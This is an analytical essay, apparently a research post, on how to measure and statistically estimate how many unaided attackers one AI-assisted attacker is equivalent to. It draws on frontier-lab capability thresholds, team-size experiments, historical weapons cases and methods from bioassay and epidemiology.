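The CB-2 threshold covers novel weapons, and in April 2026 it also referred to significant help, to groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic acknowledged that many models had already passed the threshold if it was read literally, because they made such teams more productive. Anthropic had meant a much larger change, like having a world-leading expert always available. The literal reading concerns the labour ratio, while the intended one concerns substitution.

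The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 replaced that wording. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. The new wording is clearly better, but it moves the threshold further from a headcount. A model below the threshold can also still be very helpful. Anthropic judged the earlier Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but thought that, without safeguards, it could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

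In April, Anthropic had also called Mythos Preview a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities". Experts working with the model produced largely feasible plans, while all the plans from biology graduates with doctorates had critical flaws. Anthropic was using the term loosely, since nobody had compared the experts with a larger group of unaided experts.

OpenAI's framework has no ratio for attacks either. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices enough help to create known threats. The "Critical" level includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For cyberattacks, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at a larger scale, which is throughput uplift of an unspecified size.

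A model can reach the Critical level for cyberattacks without assisting a human attacker. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way to qualify is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". As human working hours approach zero, the labour ratio grows without limit and stops being informative. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had placed at this level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

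Google defines its levels by harm. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if its uplift to attackers with low to medium resources results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". The level for cyberattacks is similar but doesn't specify the attackers' resources. Neither definition includes a ratio or a reduction in cost. Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed something closer to a ratio the year before. They wanted to track the cost of a representative set of attacks, as economists track inflation with a basket of goods, using measures such as completion time, success rate and the skill an attacker needs. Halving the cost of an attempt lets attackers make twice as many if money is all that limits them, but it may make no difference if they lack a skill that money can't buy.

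All three companies describe AI's effect on their own research in more numerical terms than its help to attackers. One of OpenAI's thresholds is help equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant, and another is making the same progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of its AI progress, and one of Google's levels requires AI to automate a research team's work at roughly comparable cost. This is probably because the companies have records of how fast they worked before, but no data as good on unaided attackers.

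### A specification for one study

The following specification is for a hypothetical study of cyber skills, and all its figures are invented. The study measures the equivalent-attacker ratio directly, which requires many participants. Fifty teams of eight include 400 participants but produce only 50 results, and the whole study needs 800 participants.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Question | How many unaided people, working as a team, match one person with AI? |
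| Participants | Adult computer science students who have passed one networking course and have no security training or experience |
| Task | Retrieve a marked file from an isolated practice network, identical for every group |
| Success | Submitting the exact contents of the file before the deadline, with no partial credit |
| AI system | One named version, unchanged throughout, with its usual safeguards on and permission to run commands on the participant's laptop |
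| Unaided tools | The same laptop and software, and a search engine with AI answers switched off; the organisers block AI sites and record screens in every group |
| Time | The same 16 working hours over two consecutive days for everyone |
| Money | $100 per group, whatever its size; the assisted person spends it on AI use, and unaided groups may buy any tool or reference work that doesn't use AI |
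| Equipment | One laptop per person and one copy of the practice network per group |
| Outside help | None, though members of a team may talk freely to each other |
| Groups | 50 assisted individuals, 50 unaided individuals, and 50 unaided teams each of two, four and eight |
| Assignment | A computer program assigns participants to conditions and teams at random |
| Dropouts | An individual who quits counts as a failure; a team continues without the missing member and keeps its original size in the analysis |
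| AI alone | 50 further runs in which the AI gets the task instructions, the same time and $100 of use, with no human help |
| Reported ratio | The smallest unaided group size whose success rate is at least the assisted rate, given as a range: if teams of four reach it and smaller groups don't, "more than 2 and at most 4"; if no size reaches it, "more than 8" |

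## How success grows with the number of unaided people

An ordinary trial would need only 100 of the 800 participants in that hypothetical study, half with AI and half without. The other 700 work in unaided teams. They are needed to calculate the ratio because it depends on the unaided curve, which relates the number of unaided people to the result they achieve.

### Candidate curves

Suppose again that one unaided person succeeds 10% of the time and one assisted person 40% (invented figures). The simplest curve assumes that people succeed or fail independently. If each has a chance p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

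P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The same formula can describe a team. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, assumed that a team solves a puzzle if at least one member could have solved it alone. This requires the other members to recognise the right answer and not to persuade whoever found it to abandon it.

Their second model lets members pool their skills. The task has several parts, and the team succeeds if it has somebody who can do each part, even if nobody can do them all. If p₁ is the chance that one person can do the first part, p₂ the second and so on, and the parts are independent, then

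P = [1 − (1 − p₁)^k] × [1 − (1 − p₂)^k] × …

For example, someone who succeeds 10% of the time at a task with two equally hard parts must complete each part about 32% of the time, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. If two such people work together, they have a 53% chance of completing each part and a 28% chance of completing both. If they work separately, the chance that at least one of them completes the whole task is only 19%.

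Real teams also lose some productivity by working together. *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (Steiner, 1966) distinguishes what a group could accomplish from what it does accomplish, which also depends on its members' motivation and coordination. In a hypothetical team of 16 where each member spends 5% of their time dealing with each of the others, this takes up 75% of everyone's time, so the team does the work of four people.

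| Unaided curve (invented p of 10%) | 1 person | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Smallest group to reach 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 5 |
| Pooled skills, two parts | 10% | 28% | 61% | 91% | over 99% | 3 |
| Independent attempts with coordination losses | 10% | 18% | 30% | 42% | 34% | 7 |
| Everyone stuck at the same step | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | none |

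The same trial result therefore gives an equivalent-attacker ratio of 3, 5 or 7, or no ratio. With coordination losses, an unaided team does best with 10 or 11 people, succeeding 44% of the time. If AI had raised the success rate to 50%, no unaided team with these losses could match it, although seven unaided people working independently could.

The formulas for independent attempts and pooled skills assume that group members are drawn at random from a population, but attackers seldom form groups that way. A group of friends or classmates may all lack the same skill, which makes the curve flatter. An organiser who recruits people for the skills the group lacks could do better than the pooled-skills curve predicts. None of the curves accounts for the higher risk of discovery in a larger group.

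### Experiments with teams of different sizes

Lorge and Solomon tested their models on an experiment that Marjorie Shaw published in 1932. Shaw gave three puzzles, such as how to ferry jealous husbands and their wives across a river, to 21 individuals and five teams of four. On one puzzle, 14% of the individuals succeeded, so four people working separately would have a 46% chance of at least one success. Three of the five teams solved it, more than predicted, but with only five teams the difference could well be luck.

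None of the 21 individuals solved another of the puzzles, so the formula predicts that no team would either, but three of the five teams did. Lorge and Solomon rejected the model of independent attempts for that puzzle. Still, 21 people are too few to show that the individual success rate was zero. If it had been 13%, there would have been a 1-in-20 chance of seeing no successes, and the formula would have predicted that 43% of teams would succeed. Novices often fail completely in uplift trials, but a score of zero among a few individuals is weak evidence of what a team of them could do.

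The pooled model fits Shaw's teams better. Lorge and Solomon assumed that 15% of people could solve both parts of the first puzzle, 15% only the first part, 15% only the second and 55% neither, which predicts a success rate of 61% for teams of four. But they chose these percentages to reproduce the observed 60%, much as Dupuy chose his multipliers to fit past battles. The first move is more informative, because 13 of the 21 people working alone got it wrong and none of the teams did, as one would expect if only one member has to see the right move.

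*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006) tested how well individuals and groups of two to five could work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers. On each trial, they proposed an equation in letters, saw the answer in letters, then made a guess and learned whether it was right. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Scientific American reported that pairs did only as well as two separate people. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three beat both pairs and the best of three separate people on a similar puzzle.

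In Laughlin's experiment, groups of three, four and five did about equally well. A person with AI who matched the group of three would also match the group of five, so their ratio could be anything from 3 to 5. The specification in the previous section avoids this ambiguity by using the smallest group that matches. But if the assisted person did slightly better than all these groups, the ratio could be 6 or 60, or might not exist.

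*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) tested a much wider range of team sizes on more realistic work. Online workers had an hour to go through 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines and map the damage. The 47 teams ranged from one person to 32. Larger teams produced better maps, but people in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, even though each person's pay depended on their own activity.

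Mao and colleagues also made "synthetic teams" by combining the reports of randomly chosen people who had worked alone. Small synthetic teams generally did better than real teams of the same size. But synthetic teams' scores peaked at about eight people and then fell, because each extra person added wrong reports as well as right ones. Members of real teams could correct each other's mistakes. Real teams of 16 or more scored 0.54 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for synthetic teams of that size. The formula for independent attempts leaves out this problem because it assumes failures are harmless, but attackers with eight plans, of which one would work, are much worse off if they can't tell which one it is.

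On some tasks, extra people don't seem to help. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports an average creativity score of 0.155 for human teams of three and 0.142 for teams of six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Teams of AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.280 with three agents and 0.271 with six. The AI teams scored less than twice as high as the human teams, but if human scores really don't rise with team size, no number of people would match them.

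### The Procter & Gamble experiment

*The Cybernetic Teammate* comes closest to measuring how many people AI assistance is equivalent to. In 2024, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants had a day to develop an idea, such as a new product or better packaging, for a real problem in their own business unit. Experts who didn't know how each idea had been produced scored its quality from 1 to 10.

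The table gives average quality relative to people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average.

| Condition | Ideas submitted | Average quality | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

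Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that individuals with AI matched unaided pairs. This supports a ratio of roughly 2 or more, but the experiment can't give an upper limit because it had no unaided teams of three. If every extra person added as much as the second did, one person with AI would match about 2.5 people without it. If a third person added nothing, no unaided team would reach the +0.37 scored by individuals with AI. The estimates are also uncertain, since the published standard errors imply that the true gap could be anywhere from 0.09 in favour of unaided pairs to 0.35 in favour of individuals with AI.

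The second person in each pair also had different expertise from the first, so the experiment doesn't show what another person of the same kind would add. Among employees who seldom worked on new products, AI raised the quality of an individual's idea by 0.32, while working in an unaided pair raised it by only 0.02. The figure for pairs is very imprecise, but it suggests that extra people who are equally unfamiliar with the work may be a poor substitute for AI. With AI, these employees did about as well alone as unaided pairs that included someone experienced, so the effect of AI was closer to replacing a specialist than to adding more people.

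The comparison also changes if only exceptional results matter. Individuals with AI reached the top 10% slightly less often than unaided pairs did, and both groups' differences from unaided individuals could be due to chance. Only pairs with AI reached it clearly more often than unaided individuals. An attacker who needs one excellent plan might therefore get less from AI than one would expect from the average scores.

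Two unaided people could also work separately and submit two ideas. If quality follows a bell curve and the company always picks the better idea, that idea is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above average, which beats both the unaided pair working together and the individual with AI. Part of this advantage would come from luck in the scoring. But for a company good at judging ideas, two separate people could still do better than one with AI, which would put the ratio below 2.

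The equivalence therefore holds for the average quality of early product ideas that experienced staff, mostly strangers to each other, can write in a day. It doesn't cover physical work or tasks where a step either works or fails. GPT-4 is far weaker than the AI models of late 2026, so the ratio for the same task might now be higher.

### Other experiments with AI and team size

*Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong, 2024) used larger teams. Participants wrote articles about careers and a digital strategy for a retail chain. Unaided teams of three to five people scored 5.59 out of 10 on average, and individuals with GPT-4 scored 5.22. At face value, one person with AI was worth less than a team of three to five.

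The individuals finished much faster, and after a statistical adjustment for time the gap was no longer significant. Li and colleagues conclude that individuals with AI can match a traditional team if they spend as long on the task. That conclusion relies on the adjustment, because nobody ran an experiment in which everyone had the same amount of time. People who chose to work longer may simply have been more conscientious. Li and colleagues also tested the individuals in a separate experiment, so participants weren't randomly assigned to work alone or in a team. And because nobody worked alone without AI, we can't tell from the results how much AI helped the individuals.

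This result and the Procter & Gamble result can't reliably be combined to put the ratio between 2 and 5, because the two experiments used different tasks, participants and scoring. Either experiment might have produced a different ratio on the other's task.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a later experiment by Ju and Aral, in which participants designed advertisements for a think tank in pairs, either with another person or with an AI. Human-AI pairs produced 60 to 73% more advertisements than human pairs, and people clicked on both groups' advertisements about equally often. An equivalent headcount should be easier to find for this kind of work, because the advertisements from separate pairs add up. However, the experiment included only one size of human team.

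Researchers who study people working with AI rarely vary the number of people. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) found that 34 of the experimental papers it reviewed paired one human with one AI, and only 13 used several humans with one AI. Even these 13 mostly examine how people who already have AI work together, not how many people without it would do as well.

### Weapons programmes run by groups and individuals

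Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had thousands of members, plenty of money and trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried to make and use biological weapons, but is not known to have killed anyone with them. Its chemical programme produced a nerve agent, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, had sent them alone. Ivins died before trial, and a National Academy of Sciences committee later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from.

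If the Justice Department was right, one person did something that Aum, a large organisation, had failed to do. Headcount also can't explain why Aum failed with biological weapons and succeeded with chemical ones. It isn't clear which headcount to use for Aum, since only a small part of its membership worked on weapons.

Expertise and access are better explanations. Ivins had spent decades working with the organism and had access to a government laboratory. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a separate kind of threat because they can get around checks that would stop an outsider. In the pooled model, a large group may not make up for a missing specialist. If one person in 1,000 can do some essential part of a task, a group of 100 random people has only about a 10% chance of including such a person.

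Two cases can't establish how success depends on the number of attackers, and these two are well known partly because they ended in attacks. Failed attempts by individuals and small groups are much less likely to appear in the record. But the cases show that a prediction based on the number of attackers could be very wrong if it ignores their skills.

### The missing trial

The field lacks an uplift trial that also tests unaided teams of several sizes. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study with 527 participants, a large number for this field. The study compared plans that people wrote with and without AI, but didn't vary how many people worked on each plan.

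The hypothetical study in the previous section would fill this gap, but even with 800 participants, its answer would be rough. If 40% of the 50 assisted people succeeded, the 95% interval for their success rate would run from about 26% to 54%. If unaided people succeed 10% of the time and the curve for independent attempts is exactly right, the ratio could then be anywhere from about 3 to 7. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many people, or 3,200 if the whole study grew in proportion.

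Recruiting enough participants would be hard. Amazon's researchers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants. At that rate, 800 participants would require more than 10,000 invitations, and 3,200 would require more than 42,000. Studying laboratory work would be harder still. In a trial of 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) found that only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core workflow. At that success rate, 50 assisted people would produce two or three successes, too few for a reliable comparison with an unaided group.

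A cheaper trial could use 250 people: 50 individuals with AI, 100 without it, and 25 unaided teams of four. The organisers would divide a harmless practice task into parts whose results they could check. Whenever an unaided individual got stuck on a part, the organisers would record the failure, supply the solution and let the person continue. Lorge and Solomon suggested a procedure like this to measure which parts of a puzzle each person can do.

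A computer could then draw random groups of any size from the 100 unaided individuals, as Mao and colleagues did. The share of groups with at least one member who completed every part gives the curve for independent attempts. The share of groups in which each part was completed by at least one member gives the curve for pooled skills. If nearly everyone fails at the same part, both curves will be nearly flat, so the method doesn't have to assume that the parts are independent. But it ignores the time that a real team saves by working on different parts at once.

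The results from the 25 real teams would show which curve is closer to the truth. In the invented example, teams of four would succeed 34% of the time if their members made independent attempts and 61% of the time if they pooled their skills. Twenty-five teams would usually be enough to distinguish these two rates, but not to distinguish 34% from the 30% expected with coordination losses. If the teams of four did worse than the assisted individuals, the organisers could then recruit teams of eight, which account for half the participants in the full study. Software such as *Pairit* (2026), a platform for live experiments with any mix of humans and AI agents, could make an online version cheaper to set up.

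The main risk is extending the curve beyond the team sizes the trial tests. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, small real teams generally did worse than synthetic ones, while teams of 16 or more did better. Someone who tested only teams of four would have expected the larger teams to do worse too.

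## Calculating the ratio and its uncertainty

Until somebody runs a trial with unaided teams of several sizes, anyone calculating an equivalent-attacker ratio has to use results for individuals and an assumed curve for how unaided performance changes with team size. The method depends on whether the trial of individuals recorded successes, scores or hours.

### Success rates

Write p₀ for the unaided success rate and p₁ for the assisted one. Then

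success ratio = p₁ / p₀

attempts ratio = ln(1 − p₁) / ln(1 − p₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The second formula comes from the curve for independent attempts: set 1 − (1 − p₀)^k equal to p₁ and solve for k, the number of unaided people.

Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 20% (invented rates). The success ratio is 4.0 and the attempts ratio is about 4.35. If AI instead raises the rate from 50% to 90%, the success ratio is only 1.8 but the attempts ratio is about 3.3.

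The two ratios differ because the success ratio counts every success, while the attempts ratio depends only on whether there was at least one. Two people who each succeed half the time average one success between them. But both succeed a quarter of the time, when the second success adds nothing to the attempts ratio, and neither succeeds another quarter of the time, so the chance of at least one success is 75%. At a 5% success rate, two people both succeed only once in 400 tries, so the ratios stay close. The attempts ratio is the higher of the two whenever AI helps.

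Epidemiologists have a similar pair of measures. A risk ratio compares the shares of two groups that have died by the end of a period, and a hazard ratio compares the rates at which they die at any moment. The attempts ratio has the same form as a hazard ratio, with successes in place of deaths. *Population attributable fraction*, a paper on estimating how many deaths a health risk causes, considers the two measures close when the hazard rate in the unexposed group is 0.10 or less. That limit seems too high for large effects, because at that rate the paper's formula converts a hazard ratio of 7 to a risk ratio of about 5.3.

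The attempts ratio is also very sensitive to a single person's result when nearly everyone with AI succeeds. In an invented example where half of the unaided people and 29 of 30 assisted people succeed, the ratio is 4.9. If all 30 assisted people had succeeded, it would have been infinite.

The ratio for one step of a task can be much lower than the ratio for the whole task. If a task has three independent steps and AI raises the success rate on each from 50% to 75% (invented rates), the success ratio for each step is 1.5. The chance of completing all three steps rises from 12.5% to 42%, a success ratio of 3.4 and an attempts ratio of 4.1.

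### When unaided people share an obstacle

In another invented case, half of the targets are impossible for any novice, and each novice has an independent 10% chance on each of the rest. A single novice succeeds 5% of the time, as in the first example. But the chance that at least one of k novices succeeds against a given target is now

P = 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^k)

A group of ten unaided novices succeeds 33% of the time and a group of twenty succeeds 44% of the time, but no group, however large, succeeds more than 50% of the time. If a novice with AI succeeds 60% of the time, no number of unaided novices is equivalent to that person. An analyst who knew only the success rates for one novice, 5% without AI and 60% with it, and assumed independent attempts would report a ratio of about 18.

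| Assisted success rate (invented) | Ratio if all unaided attempts are independent | Ratio if half the targets are impossible for novices |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 40% | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| 45% | 11.7 | 21.9 |
| 49% | 13.1 | 37.1 |
| 60% | 17.9 | none |

Assuming that half the targets are impossible for novices barely changes the ratio at an assisted success rate of 20%, but nearly triples it at 49%. A trial that gives each target to one novice can't show whether this assumption is right or all attempts are independent, because novices succeed 5% of the time in both cases. The organisers would have to give the same target to many novices. With 20 novices on each of 50 targets, about 18 targets would survive if all attempts were independent, and about 28 would survive if half the targets were impossible.

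The 50% ceiling applies to one target at a time. If every novice picks a different target, some will pick targets that can be attacked successfully, and the chance of at least one success keeps rising towards 100% as more novices try. The shared obstacle therefore limits attackers who will accept any victim much less than those who want one particular target or must all get past the same step.

*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) defines a similar quantity for people searching for a good match. Its "AI-equivalent sample size" is the smallest number of in-person meetings that beats using an AI platform, or infinite if no number does. For attackers, "none" would be a better word than "infinite", which sounds like an enormous effect. In the example, an assisted success rate of 51% would already have no equivalent, although it is only slightly better than what 37 novices can do.

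### Scores

A ratio of scores depends on how the marking scale is numbered, and even on a fixed scale it isn't a ratio of people. Suppose, for illustration, that unaided individuals average 40 marks and assisted individuals average 60, so the ratio of scores is 1.5. If unaided pairs also average 60, the equivalent-attacker ratio is 2. If it takes unaided teams of eight to average 60, the equivalent-attacker ratio is 8. The individual scores are the same in both cases, so the equivalent-attacker ratio can't be calculated from them alone.

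Scores can be converted into success rates if the graders know what mark a workable plan would get. Suppose the marks in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. If a plan must score at least 50 to be workable, 25% of unaided people and 75% of assisted people produce one, and the attempts ratio is 4.7. If it must score at least 70, the rates are 2.3% and 25%, and the attempts ratio is 12.6. The second ratio depends on the far end of the bell curve, where a small trial has almost no data. Neither ratio means much unless the marks track whether a plan would work.

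### Hours

A time saving is a labour ratio if both groups achieve the same result and the hours are hours of human work, including hours spent on failed attempts. Leaving out the failures can reverse the result. In an invented example, ten people without AI and ten with it each have up to 40 hours for a task. Without AI, the two most able people finish in 20 hours each. With AI, six people finish in an average of 25 hours. Comparing only those who finish makes AI appear to slow people down, because AI helped some less able people finish. When everyone's time is counted, the unaided group spent 360 hours on two successes, or 180 hours per success, and the assisted group spent 310 hours on six, or about 52 hours per success. The labour ratio is therefore about 3.5.

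Elapsed time is a poor substitute for working time. Suppose a job takes ten days, with four days of work and six days of waiting for a delivery. If AI halves the work, the job takes eight days. Elapsed time falls by a factor of 1.25, but the labour ratio is 2. Hong and colleagues had a related problem in their laboratory trial because participants worked on several tasks at once. The researchers therefore treated the time to complete a task as a sign of general efficiency rather than of speed on that task.

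Even a correct labour ratio can be converted to a headcount only if people can divide the work. With a labour ratio of 3, three unaided people can do as much by a given deadline as one assisted person if they split the job perfectly, but they will do less if one part has to wait for another.

### Relative potency

Drug testers have an established method for comparing two dose-response curves. To compare two batches of a drug, they measure the response to several doses of each. The relative potency is the ratio of the doses that have the same effect. If 1 milligram of the new batch has the same effect as 4 milligrams of the reference batch, the new batch has a relative potency of 4. The equivalent-attacker ratio is the same measure, with numbers of people in place of milligrams.

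PMDA's *Bioassays*, a guidance text from Japan's medicines regulator, gives formulas for several kinds of curve. In the simplest case, the response rises in a straight line with the dose for both the new batch and the reference, and the two lines start from the same point. The relative potency is then the slope of the new batch's line divided by the slope of the reference line. The success ratio is a relative potency in this sense, because each unaided person adds p₀ to the expected number of successes and each assisted person adds p₁. The attempts ratio is also a relative potency if −ln(1 − P) replaces the number of successes as the response.

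In another common case, the response rises by a fixed amount each time the dose doubles. Plotted against the logarithm of the dose, the two batches then give parallel lines, and

log(relative potency) = (a₁ − a₀) / b

where a₁ and a₀ are the heights at which the new and reference lines cross the vertical axis, and b is their common slope. Suppose one unaided person scores 40, one assisted person scores 60, and both kinds of team gain 10 marks each time they double in size (invented marks). The gap of 20 marks is worth two doublings, so the ratio is 4. It is 4 for teams of any size, because the lines never get closer together.

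If assisted teams gain only 5 marks per doubling, the lines converge. One assisted person still matches four unaided people, but four assisted people match eight unaided, and sixteen match only sixteen. The ratio falls from 4 to 2 to 1, so no single number describes the AI's effect. For this reason, PMDA allows testers to calculate a relative potency only if the curves have similar shapes. S-shaped curves must have the same upper limit to count as similar, so the curves for unaided novices who can never exceed 50% and assisted novices who can reach 80% would not qualify.

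The curves can have different shapes when AI is involved. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) compared how well groups of people and groups of GPT-4o runs recognise emotions. GPT-4o started ahead, but human groups improved much more as they grew. On one task, human crowds reached 99.8% accuracy and GPT-4o crowds reached 95.9%, probably because runs of the same model make similar mistakes that don't cancel out. People who take advice from the same AI may share its mistakes too. In that case, if one assisted attacker were equivalent to five unaided attackers, ten assisted attackers would be equivalent to fewer than 50.

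PMDA describes two ways of checking that curves are similar. A difference test looks for evidence that the shapes differ, so noisy data perversely pass more easily than precise data. An equivalence test requires the measured difference to fall within limits that the testers chose beforehand. The equivalence test is much better for uplift trials, whose data are usually noisy. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab* reports that statisticians used an equivalence test for this cancer drug and estimated a sample's potency only after its curve had passed. The method also covers pass-or-fail results, which EDQM's *CombiStats*, software for analysing drug tests under European rules, can handle.

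Environmental scientists sometimes have to calculate equivalents when the condition fails. *Contribution of Priority PAHs and POPs to Ah Receptor-Mediated Activities* measured the pollution in sediment from the River Elbe as an equivalent amount of dioxin. Most of the extracts never produced more than a quarter of dioxin's maximum response, so the researchers compared concentrations at that response level. Uplift researchers could likewise report a ratio for a modest level of success, as long as they say that it may not hold at a higher level.

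The analogy is weak because the reason to expect similar curves from two batches of one drug doesn't apply to assisted and unaided attackers. A weak batch behaves like a diluted strong one, but an assisted attacker isn't a concentrated version of an unaided one.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) calculates how many simulated survey answers a researcher can use before the results become misleadingly precise. For yes-or-no questions, it treats that number as the number of real respondents the model is worth. This method relies on a known formula for how a survey's precision grows with the number of respondents, and nobody has an equivalent formula for attackers.

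### Intervals for a ratio

If 5 of 100 unaided people and 20 of 100 assisted people succeed (invented counts), the success ratio is 4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 10.2. The attempts ratio is 4.35, with an interval from about 1.6 to 11.6. The intervals are lopsided because a ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so statisticians usually calculate them for the ratio's logarithm and then convert back.

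This simple method works badly when successes are few. Paciorek, Stone and Wehner (2017) tested it and nine others in *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather*. They study how many times more likely greenhouse gas emissions make an extreme event such as a drought, which is also a ratio of two rates. For each of 100 combinations of sample size, ratio and event probability, they simulated 5,000 datasets and checked how often each method's interval contained the true ratio.

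The popular bootstrap methods did poorly. A bootstrap draws repeated random samples from the data to see how much the result varies. If no unaided person succeeded, the unaided success rate is zero in every sample, so the bootstrap shows no variation in that rate. Koopman's 1984 method did better and gives a lower limit even when no unaided person succeeded, though its upper limits were sometimes too low. Hong and colleagues used it for their trial. *Compbdt*, a paper on software for comparing diagnostic tests, cites a comparison of 73 methods that favoured one closely related to Koopman's.

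Paciorek and colleagues also separate sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows, from uncertainty about whether the climate model is right, which doesn't. The equivalent-attacker ratio has both kinds of uncertainty. Even if a trial with a million people had established that AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 40%, the ratio would be about 10 if unaided attempts are independent and about 15 if half the targets are impossible. A confidence interval for the attempts ratio doesn't include this second kind of uncertainty.

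### When no unaided person succeeds

Suppose none of 30 unaided people succeed and 12 of 30 assisted people do (invented counts). The success ratio is then 40% divided by zero, which is undefined. But as with Shaw's 21 puzzle-solvers, the lack of successes in a small group doesn't show that the true unaided rate is zero.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of a quick rule for such cases. If something hasn't happened in n patients, the upper 95% limit for its probability is about 3/n, which for 30 people is 10%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact limit:

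upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the accepted risk of error. With α at 0.05 and n at 30, the limit is 9.5%.

If the unaided rate is at most 9.5% and the assisted rate is 40%, the success ratio is at least 4.2 and the attempts ratio is at least 5.1. But the 40% is also uncertain. Koopman's method allows for chance in both groups, and its 95% interval for the success ratio starts at about 3.5 and has no upper limit, so the trial provides only a lower bound on the ratio.

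Drug regulators require companies to use the 3/n rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Assuming the highest plausible rate is cautious for side effects because it avoids understating the harm, but in an uplift trial, a higher assumed unaided rate makes the AI seem less helpful to attackers and can understate the risk. An analyst who uses 9.5% as the unaided rate therefore gets a ratio near the bottom of the plausible range.

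Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper limits can backfire in this way when people use them in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects to using the 3/n rule to compare treatments, because the pessimism compounds. Winkler, Smith and Fryback prefer a Bayesian analysis. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what was known before the trial, and updates it with the results. The analyst then uses the whole updated distribution in the next calculation, rather than just its upper end.

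The prior matters a lot when there are no successes. After 0 successes in 30, two standard priors meant to be neutral give average unaided success rates of 3.1% and 1.6%. Dividing 40% by these gives success ratios of about 13 and 25. Winkler, Smith and Fryback therefore recommend a prior based on real information, such as results from similar tasks. That is sensible, but the information can be wrong. For Hong and colleagues' trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected almost twice as many unaided novices to complete the core workflow as did.

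### Pooling results across tasks

If a trial includes several tasks with few successes on each, a Bayesian model can combine the results. Partial pooling is a compromise between assuming that AI has the same effect on every task and analysing each task alone. It moves each task's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the task has less data.

Suppose, for illustration, that the average success ratio across tasks is 2 and one task has a ratio of 6. If few people completed that task, the task's own ratio might get a weight of 20% in the model and the average a weight of 80%. Combining them on a logarithmic scale gives an estimate of 6^0.2 × 2^0.8, or about 2.5. With plenty of data and a weight of 80% on the task's own ratio, the estimate would be about 4.8.

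The logarithmic scale also matters when averaging ratios. If AI makes people four times as likely to succeed at one task and a quarter as likely at another, the ordinary average is 2.1, as if AI helped overall. The geometric mean, which the bevacizumab statisticians used to combine estimates, is 1, meaning no overall effect.

Hong and colleagues applied partial pooling to five laboratory tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had succeeded, so their pooled estimate is weaker evidence than one from a planned analysis. Other models they tried gave broadly similar estimates.

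Pooling makes sense if AI helps by a similar amount on each task. If AI is decisive at one step and useless at the next, the average describes neither step. An attacker who has to complete every step is limited by the one where AI helps least, and partial pooling moves the estimate for that step towards the higher estimates for the others.

### How many participants a trial needs

For a comparison of two success rates, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

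n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% therefore takes 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

| Unaided rate | Assisted rate | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
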